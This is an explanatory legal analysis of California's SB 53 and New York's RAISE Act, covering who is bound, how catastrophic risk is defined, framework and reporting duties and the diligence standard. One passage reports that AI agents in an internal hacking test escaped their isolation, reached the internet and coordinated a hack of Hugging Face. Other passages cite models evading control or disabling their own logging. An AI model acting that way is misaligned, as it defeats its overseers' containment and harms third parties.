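# Catastrophic risk assessment duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

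## What are the two laws, and whom do they bind?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are US state laws that require the largest artificial intelligence developers to plan for catastrophic accidents and misuse, and to publish part of that planning. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require a large developer to write and follow a framework (a document setting out how it manages, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk) and to publish summaries of its risk assessments of new models. If it fails to do so, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

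Neither law specifies how thorough those assessments must be. One developer might spend months trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities while another runs a few standard tests in an afternoon, and both could publish a summary of a "risk assessment". Whether the laws treat the two alike depends on their wording, starting with the definitions. New York adopted California's definitions almost word for word in 2026, so one description covers both.

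### The 10^26 line

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data and general-purpose output that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a million billion operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform that many. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

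The count of operations includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations. This is below the threshold, so the company has no duties under either law. Over the next year, it uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on a round of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, and then 1 × 10^25 on a second round. The total is now 1.05 × 10^26, so the company has a frontier model, although no single run reached the threshold. If it had planned all three stages at the outset, it would have been a frontier developer from the first day of training, because the definition also covers a person who "intends to use" that much computing power.

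Revenue determines whether a frontier developer counts as large. Suppose the company took in $300 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, and crossed the compute threshold in the summer of 2027. For the rest of that year it is a frontier developer but not a large one, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. It becomes large on 1 January 2028. A small laboratory owned by a parent with very high revenue gets no such grace period, because the parent's revenue counts too.

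Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also have a framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The penalty clauses in both states apply only to large frontier developers, so these acts set no fines for smaller ones that breach their duties.

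The text is less clear about a company that fine-tunes another company's model. If a start-up downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds a little training, the resulting model exceeds the compute threshold because the original run counts. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, and the start-up has used very little. The text is probably better read as excluding the start-up.

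Businesses that only use a frontier model or build products on one have no duties under either law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. California's law has neither provision.

### Which companies are over it

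Neither statute names a company. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York's announcement of its registration system named none either. Observers, including Chip Dispatch in *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), generally assume that OpenAI and Anthropic are covered. Google, Meta and xAI are the other companies usually suggested.

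The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a narrower answer in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The paper relies on the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that basis the laws would bind two companies. This is very likely an undercount. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and they know especially little about the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that the statutes include in the total. The laws also cover models still in training, which appear on no public list.

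So for now a company largely decides for itself whether it is covered. New York's act will make this easier to check, because it requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have registered. SB 53 doesn't require such a list, but it does require the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favor ones that people other than the developer can verify. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, still listed which companies the law should cover among California's open design choices.

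### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A large developer's framework and risk assessments are about catastrophic risk, which the two states define in identical terms. (The duty to report critical safety incidents reaches further, for example to a loss of control over a model that injures a single person.) A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage or loss exceeding $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

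1. give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition covers "use" and "storage", a model can pose a catastrophic risk before any customer touches it, for example by escaping from the developer's own computers. "Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Because the harm must come from a "single incident", two thousand unconnected thefts of $1 million each would not qualify, even though they total more than $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count toward the $1 billion.

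The second kind of conduct includes a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervises it. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack seems to fall outside this category, however many people die, unless the model also evades its user's control. Weapons assistance has no such condition, and typically a human asks for it.

The definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions. The first covers information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. Repeating a chemistry textbook therefore does not count as a catastrophic risk, but a developer cannot rely on this exclusion if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which includes most military and intelligence use. The third covers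 harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This last exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

Lawmakers widened the definition somewhat as they revised it. According to CSIS, earlier drafts set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths, the final texts lowered it to 50, and New York added loss of control only in its 2026 rewrite. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, but neither state's definition does. Neither act defines "foreseeable", so it is unclear whether a developer must look for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

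### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

SB 53 grew out of a defeat. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that went much further. It would have placed duties on developers, on the operators of large computing clusters and on auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In the veto message, which CSIS quotes, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. (SB 53, which Newsom did sign, also applies only to the largest models.)

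In the same month, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for a study of what California should do instead. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify". Its reasoning was that companies know most about their own models, so the state should require them to publish information about their systems and set up ways for independent people to check their safety claims and risk assessments. To that end, the study recommended outside evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

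Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It includes the whistleblower protections and the incident reports. According to CSIS, a duty to retain a third-party evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 but removed before the final text, so a developer now has to disclose only how far it involved outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The statute therefore keeps more of the "trust" half of the idea than the "verify" half. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a working version of the whole idea, though their assessment is not fully independent, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both their study and the 2025 one. Even they conclude that California will need to strengthen its means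 of evaluation and assessment.

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, only after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers. The second chamber passed the rewrite on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite repealed the original text and replaced it with a new article modeled on SB 53.

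The change removed the original RAISE Act's tier for cheap models made by distillation, a technique in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. CSIS thinks legislators wrote that tier with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind, whose R1 model had shown in January 2025 how capable an inexpensive system could be. Without the tier, the act does not cover powerful models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also set explicit standards of care for developers, but SB 53 and the final RAISE Act do not.

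### The legal position in December 2026

SB 53 currently binds developers as Newsom signed it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two AI auditing statutes from California's 2026 session, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reviewed the state's laws on 17 November and still found only SB 53 binding on frontier developers. That may change, because in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

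New York's Department of Financial Services opened registration on 10 November for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January 2027. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has enacted a third, similar law, SB 315.

The federal government opposes these laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides, or "preempts", state law that conflicts with it, and a clause in SB 53 acknowledges this. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, so President Trump's order of December 2025 threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws and called for a team of lawyers to challenge those laws in court. The attorney general set up that team in January with the memorandum *Artificial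 Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026).

No court has blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and litigation so far has targeted other state AI laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, which Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) identifies as the only state law that the December order singled out. xAI is also challenging a California statute that requires developers to disclose what went into their training data. A district court refused to suspend that statute, and by July the case was before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. This is the case to watch for SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information about their models.

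Congress could override both laws with a single statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years and moved the regulation of frontier models to the federal level, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require frameworks and incident reports much as the states do, and would add compulsory independent audits. An announcement carried by Capitol Releases describes its preemption of state law as narrower than the draft's. The bill had not become law by early December. The White House has relied instead on voluntary commitments, which do not change state law. The heads of the leading AI companies signed them with the president on 29 September,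 and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

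## What must a developer write, publish and report?

A large frontier developer must produce three recurring documents: a framework for managing catastrophic risk across all its frontier models, an internal-use summary for the state covering risks from the developer's own use of those models, and a transparency report with each release. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains all three duties. New York divides them between sections 1421 and 1422 of its General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes online as *Transparency requirements* and *Reporting*. Reports of critical safety incidents follow a separate timetable.

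### The framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. Neither statute requires the developer to send the framework to an agency, although section 1429 of the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act allows the DFS office to add that requirement by rule. The framework must cover all of the developer's frontier models, including those released before the laws took effect.

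The framework must describe how the developer deals with ten matters, which California numbers (1) to (10) and New York letters (a) to (j), in the same order:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. defining and assessing the capability thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations, based on the results of those assessments;
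4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft or tampering;
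8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

The clauses on thresholds, mitigations, review, third parties and internal use describe how an assessment is meant to proceed. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might set its capability threshold at the point where a model can guide someone with an undergraduate degree in biology through work that normally takes a specialist. To test whether a model has reached that point, the developer could give it an exam, or give novices a harmless laboratory task and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. The framework has to cover both the threshold and the assessment. (The phrase "defining and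 assessing thresholds" could also mean checking periodically that the threshold itself is in the right place.) The developer may use several tiers, so that a model that crosses a low threshold gets more testing and one that crosses a high threshold gets stronger safeguards.

Mitigations are those safeguards, which in the biology example might include a filter that blocks answers about dangerous pathogens, a rule that only vetted laboratories may use the model without the filter, and tighter security around the weights. The clause ties mitigations to the results of the threshold assessments, so the framework should explain what the company does when a model exceeds a threshold. The developer chooses the measures. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that SB 53 does not specify the standards or methods that go into a framework,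 but requires the company to follow whatever it has laid out. A California State Assembly committee analysis likewise described the bill as prescribing no particular standards for these disclosures.

The review clause applies to decisions to deploy a model or to use it "extensively internally". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A public launch counts, as does supplying the model to a single business customer. Giving an outside firm access does not count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Neither act defines "extensively". Having a few researchers try out an unfinished model would probably not count as extensive use, but using a model to write most of the company's code probably would.

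Under the framework, third parties may assess the risks, check that the mitigations work, or both. In the biology example, one outside team might test how much the unfiltered model can answer, and another might try to get an answer past the filter. The acts do not specify who qualifies as a third party, how independent it must be or how much access it should have. The framework has to describe the developer's own practice on this point.

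A separate clause covers risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", for example by turning off the logging of its own actions. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The article gives the example of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet together and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

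A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but neither act defines the phrase. The developer must instead explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough. One company might go by the amount of additional training, and another might rerun a few evaluations and look for a jump in the scores. The choice of test directly affects when the public sees a new report.

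### Reviewing and changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Singer and Phillips-Robins summarize this as a duty to update the framework every year, which goes a little further than the text. If a review finds nothing to change, the developer can keep the old version and need not publish anything about the review. The framework must also list any criteria that trigger an update, so a developer may commit itself to earlier revisions. For instance, it could promise to revisit its thresholds whenever a model shows a dangerous ability that its tests had not predicted.

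A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Neither act defines "material", but raising a capability threshold or dropping a type of test would very likely qualify. The 30 days appear to run from the change itself, so the developer may use the new version internally for several weeks before the public can read it. The developer doesn't need the state's approval for the change, and the acts don't specify what the justification must contain.

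### The internal-use summary

Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. Whether it must carry out such an assessment is a separate question. In California, the summary goes to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, run by the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to the secure portal for submitting summaries. Developers and the public can also use the portal to report incidents. In New York, the summary goes to the DFS office, which EconoTimes calls the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

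A developer can replace the three-month cycle with "another reasonable schedule". In California, the developer sets the schedule and notifies Cal OES in writing. In New York, the developer must request a schedule, and the DFS office must agree to it. A company that wanted to report twice a year could therefore switch in California by giving notice, if the schedule was reasonable, but would have to keep submitting quarterly summaries in New York until the office agreed.

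The public does not see these summaries. Section 22757.13 of the California code, as reproduced by AGORA, requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. New York requires "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to personnel "authorized to know the information". Both states also exempt the summaries from their public-records laws. New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to reports of internal-use assessments made "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. The drafters probably copied the reference from California's law, which puts the duty in the same section as the framework. A court would likely still read the exemption as covering the summaries, because the act separately requires a confidential channel for them.

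The DFS office can pass the New York summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and it must consider sending them to the state attorney general "as appropriate". Summaries it passes on remain exempt from disclosure. In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries. It does not expressly ban sharing them, but the omission, together with the need-to-know rule, suggests that the legislature meant them to stay with Cal OES.

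The two states' annual reports differ in a similar way. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymized and aggregated form. The DFS office's annual reports start a year later and may also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. This could include general findings from the summaries, as long as the report does not compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

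### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same time. A model that was already on the market when the law took effect needs no report until the developer substantially modifies it. Every frontier developer, large or not, has to include seven basic facts:

- the developer's website;
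- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it can produce, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on using it.

A large developer must add four summaries. The first two cover its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework and the results of those assessments. If the developer ran the comparison of novices with and without the model's help, for example, it would summarize how the trial worked and how much better the assisted group did. The third summary states the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, which could range from no involvement to a long independent study. The last covers the other steps the developer took to fulfill the framework for this model, such as applying safeguards and reviewing the model before release. The acts set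 no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries.

Developers may put all this into a larger document. The statutes mention system cards and model cards, which AI companies already publish with new models to describe their abilities, tests and limitations. A system card that contains the required information counts as compliance, so a company's transparency report may be spread over a few pages of a much longer document. A clause in California's law also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. New York's law omits this clause.

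Both acts forbid every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers are also forbidden from making such statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. A claim in a blog post or an interview could breach the ban, because the wording is not limited to the required documents. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

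### Redactions

A developer may redact documents it publishes under these rules where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, it might explain that it removed two paragraphs on laboratory methods because they could help someone grow a pathogen. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

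The redaction rule applies only to the published documents, meaning the framework and the transparency report, and not to the internal-use summary, which the developer sends to the state in confidence. It also covers only redactions, not details the developer omits when summarizing its work in the transparency report. If a company runs forty tests and describes the most important ten, it has not redacted the other thirty, so this rule does not require it to explain their absence or keep the results for five years.

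### Where the two texts differ

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require frameworks that cover the same ten matters and transparency reports with the same contents. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two statutes' frameworks and reports "identical", but the opening words of the framework duty differ. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the ten matters, while the RAISE Act requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

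| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Review of framework | At least once a year | Same |
| Material change to framework | Publish and justify within 30 days | Same |
| Transparency report | Seven facts and four summaries, by the time of release; more encouraged | Same facts and summaries; no encouragement clause |
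| Internal-use summary goes to | Cal OES | DFS office |
| Schedule for that summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the DFS office agrees to |
| Sharing that summary with other officials | Not mentioned | At the DFS office's discretion |
| Redactions | Describe, justify, keep the original for five years | Same |

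The clause on third parties shows what New York's wording might add. A statement that the company works with outside experts where appropriate arguably describes an approach. A detailed description of how the company handles the matter would seem to need more, such as at what stage evaluators see a model, what access they get and what the company does with their findings. No court has yet ruled on the point. A company that publishes a single framework for both states will have to satisfy New York's wording from January, and readers in California will see the same document.

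### An example: one model from March to August

Fenwick AI is an invented company with offices in San Francisco and New York and revenue of $900 million in 2026. It is a large frontier developer throughout 2027. Its framework is already on its website, and the company last reviewed it in November 2026. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

On 1 March 2027 Fenwick's engineers begin using a new frontier model for most of their programming. This is extensive internal use, so before that date the company must carry out whatever review it promised in its framework. It does not have to publish anything, because no third party has access to the model. The first document due is the internal-use summary of 31 March, which covers a risk assessment Fenwick made in February. Fenwick sends the summary to Cal OES and the DFS office, but not to the public.

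Suppose Fenwick wants to report only in June and December, and writes to both agencies in mid-March to tell them. If the schedule is reasonable, its next California summary is due on 30 June. In New York, the 31 March deadline still applies unless the DFS office agrees to the change before then.

In April Fenwick gives an outside biosecurity firm access to the model for testing. Access for evaluation is not deployment, so Fenwick still owes no transparency report. Someone who read only the company's required publications would not yet know that the model existed.

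Fenwick releases the model to customers on 15 June. By that day it must publish the transparency report on its website, which it does as part of a system card. The card gives the seven basic facts, summarizes the February assessment and the biosecurity firm's tests along with the results, states how far the firm was involved, and lists the other steps Fenwick took under its framework. Fenwick has blacked out a description of one laboratory task to protect public safety, with a note explaining why, and must keep the full version until June 2032 if the five years run from publication. The engineers are still using the model and Fenwick has reassessed the risks of that use, so it sends both agencies another internal-use summary on 30 June.

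On 10 July Fenwick changes its framework to promise outside testing before release only for new models that cross a capability threshold, instead of for every new model. The change is material, so Fenwick has until 9 August to publish the new framework and its justification for the change. Anyone can read them, and Fenwick does not have to send either agency a copy. The June transparency report stays as it is, because a change to the framework does not require a new one. The annual review is still due by November, unless Fenwick reviewed the whole framework when it made the July change.

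The two internal-use summaries and the blacked-out passage remain confidential. In California, only the Cal OES staff who need the summaries may see them, while in New York the DFS office may share them with the attorney general. Fenwick keeps the complete test records, since these provisions only require it to publish or send summaries of its assessments.

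## What standard of diligence do the statutes set?

No operative clause of SB 53 or the RAISE Act (that is, no clause that creates a duty or a penalty) requires a risk assessment to be reasonable, adequate or rigorous. Anyone looking for a standard of diligence, the level of care and thoroughness that the law demands, has to work it out from clauses that are mostly about documents. There are three plausible readings:

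- Disclosure only. The developer must tell the public and the state what it does about catastrophic risk, but may do as much or as little as it likes.
- The developer's own standard. The developer decides how to assess risk, writes its decision into its framework and must then do what it wrote. The law adds a low minimum that every framework has to meet.
- Due care. The developer must take care in proportion to the dangers it can foresee, whatever its framework promises.

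Both statutes are best read as letting developers set their own standard of diligence, but no court has tested this reading, and it is unclear exactly how low the minimum is.

Suppose Fenwick AI, the invented company from the earlier example, has to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework promises a month-long laboratory trial with novices. The company runs short of time, gives the model a multiple-choice virology exam instead, and discloses the change. Fenwick has complied if the laws require only disclosure, but it has broken them if they hold a developer to its own standard.

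Now suppose Fenwick promised only the exam in its framework, ran it in an afternoon, and published an accurate summary. That would be enough under the own-standard reading, but it might well fall short of a duty of due care, because a written exam is poor evidence of whether the model can guide a novice through real laboratory work.

### Does any clause order an assessment?

Both acts mention risk assessments in connection with three documents, but neither directly orders the developer to conduct a risk assessment. The framework must describe how the developer approaches (in New York, "handles") assessing its thresholds and the risks of internal use. The transparency report must summarize assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework. The internal-use summary covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use.

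The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers to "assess whether the covered model is reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm before releasing a model. The bill used "critical harm" to mean mass casualties and comparable disasters. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 omits the assessment sentence, which is unlikely to be an oversight because Senator Wiener wrote both bills.

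The word "any" in the internal-use clause could mean "every assessment you make" or "an assessment, if you make one". Either way, the duty to send a summary begins only once an assessment exists. If Fenwick assessed its internal-use risks once a year, in January, it would have a new assessment to summarize in March but not in June, September or December. "Any" does make this duty wider than the transparency report duty, because the transparency report need only cover assessments made under the framework. If a Fenwick research team found a dangerous ability during unrelated work and assessed the internal-use risk outside the framework's procedures, that assessment would still belong in the internal-use summary.

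Legislative staff seem to have understood the bill as a disclosure law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, calls the bill "very light-touch". The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Taken literally, "whether" would let a developer answer that it does not assess them.

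California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this sentence predates the final text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it in July, with "plans" in place of "disclosures", to describe a draft that required developers to implement and publish a protocol but did not yet expressly require them to comply with it. That draft also gave developers more room to answer that they did not do something, since it required them to explain "how, if at all," they excluded some models from the protocol. The committee apparently reused the sentence after the bill had changed. The sentence is good evidence that SB 53 sets no outside standard, but much weaker evidence that a developer may choose not to assess anything.

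As enacted, the laws require more than disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it, and both states' penalty clauses cover a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Fenwick's substitution of an exam for the promised trial is therefore a violation, even if the company openly admits it.

Both acts also impose an indirect duty to assess catastrophic risk. They define a framework as documented technical and organizational protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no protocol for assessing risk does not qualify. Every large developer must have a framework and carry it out, and therefore has to assess catastrophic risk in some way.

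The statutes leave the method, timing and depth of assessment to the developer. Fenwick's framework could, for example, reserve biological testing for models trained with more than 10^27 operations. A smaller frontier model would then go on sale with no biological assessment, and no clause clearly forbids this. The best counterargument is that the framework must cover "reviewing assessments" as part of the decision to deploy a model, which implies that some assessment exists by then. A court could take this to require at least one assessment per model. But the clause implies only that assessments happen, and it would be a stretch to read it as a rule about which risks each one must cover.

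### The developer's own standard

Several of the people who shaped SB 53 described it as holding companies to standards they set themselves. In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quoted the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and, after publishing them, "will have to follow them". The words "comply with" were added to the text sometime later. An excerpt of a later analysis from the California Legislature already includes them, though it still uses the older name "safety and security protocol" for the framework.

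Speakers at the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), made similar points. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, noted that many companies had already publicly committed to basic safety testing, and called SB 53 the first legislation to hold them to those promises. Wiener also cited the companies' commitments, but emphasized transparency and making sure that protocols were in place. A press release on Wiener's California State Senate site says that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". In its letter of support, Anthropic likewise welcomed a law that would formalize what it and many of its rivals already did.

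Courts give little weight to what individual legislators and witnesses say about a bill, but these statements match the text. They also show that a law that codifies existing commitments keeps any weaknesses in them.

A framework that skips one of the ten required topics breaches the law, because the penalty clauses apply to a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". For some topics, though, a developer could probably comply by stating that it does nothing. For example, "We do not use third parties" is arguably a description of how a company approaches using third parties. A developer cannot do this for assessing, managing or mitigating catastrophic risk, because the definition of a framework requires protocols for all three.

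The word "protocols" also excludes some documents. A statement that Fenwick "takes biological risk seriously and will respond appropriately" contains no procedure anyone could follow, so it can hardly count as a technical or organizational protocol.

A more ambitious argument is that the acts require protocols *to assess* risk, and a procedure that could never reveal a risk does not assess it. If Fenwick's entire biological test were to ask the model to spell the names of five pathogens, a court would very likely find that the company had no protocol for assessing biological risk. The argument weakens as the test improves. A 200-question virology exam measures something relevant, and although many biosecurity specialists would also want a hands-on trial, the acts give a judge no standard for deciding that the exam is inadequate. The minimum therefore excludes shams and empty promises, but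 it lets the developer choose anything in the very wide range between a sham and a good assessment.

### Due care in the findings

The due-care reading relies on the legislative findings, which open each act and explain why the legislature passed it. California's finding (p), as reproduced by AGORA, is that collective safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. Finding (j) records a concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". New York's findings 10 and 7 are close copies.

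If these sentences created a duty, a developer whose model might help to kill thousands of people would have to investigate much more thoroughly than one whose model could at worst cause a billion dollars of damage. Neither could excuse a poor assessment by pointing to an undemanding framework. But both legislatures placed the findings in the first section of the act and the new legal provisions in the second. The California Supreme Court explained in *People v. Canty* (2004) that statements of intent in such an uncodified section do not create rights or enlarge the scope of the law, though a court may use them to interpret it.

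Courts would mainly use the legislative findings to interpret unclear words, such as the undefined "extensively" in the clause about internal use. If a company used a very dangerous unreleased model in one small but sensitive project, a court could cite the proportionality finding as a reason to call that use extensive. The findings could also affect the size of a penalty, which depends on "the severity of the violation". For example, skipping a promised test for a pandemic pathogen looks more severe if the legislature expected care to increase with the danger.

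The legislative findings cannot create a duty that the operative provisions leave out. Both penalty clauses list what the attorney general may sue over: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. Neither lists lack of due care, so even if a judge thought that finding (p) imposed an obligation, breaching it would carry no penalty.

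The grammar of California's finding also counts against the due-care reading. The full sentence states an intent "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The "but" suggests a contrast between the transparency the act provides and the due care the legislature hoped developers would take. The New York State Senate's text of the same sentence has "and" instead of "but", which removes the contrast, but the sentence still describes what safety will depend on and does not require anyone to do anything.

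Section 5(b) of California's act provides that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". New York's act has no such clause. Under liberal construction, when a word could be read narrowly or broadly, the court leans toward the reading that better serves the law's aims. The clause also counters the argument that a court should read any law with penalties narrowly, in the defendant's favor.

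California courts already interpret public-protection laws broadly. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the state's supreme court held that a ban on discharging toxic chemicals into a "source of drinking water" covered lead that leached out of household faucets. But the court was interpreting an existing prohibition broadly, which is different from finding one that the legislature didn't write.

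Liberal construction would help the attorney general most in a dispute over the minimum. Suppose Fenwick's framework described its biological assessment in one vague sentence and the company argued that this was protocol enough. The state could reply that such a sentence defeats the act's purposes, which include giving the public "timely and accurate information" through "standardized, and objective reporting". That is a strong argument for more disclosure but a much weaker one for better assessment, because transparency is the purpose the legislature stated most plainly, and a clear description of a weak test satisfies it.

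### What earlier versions required

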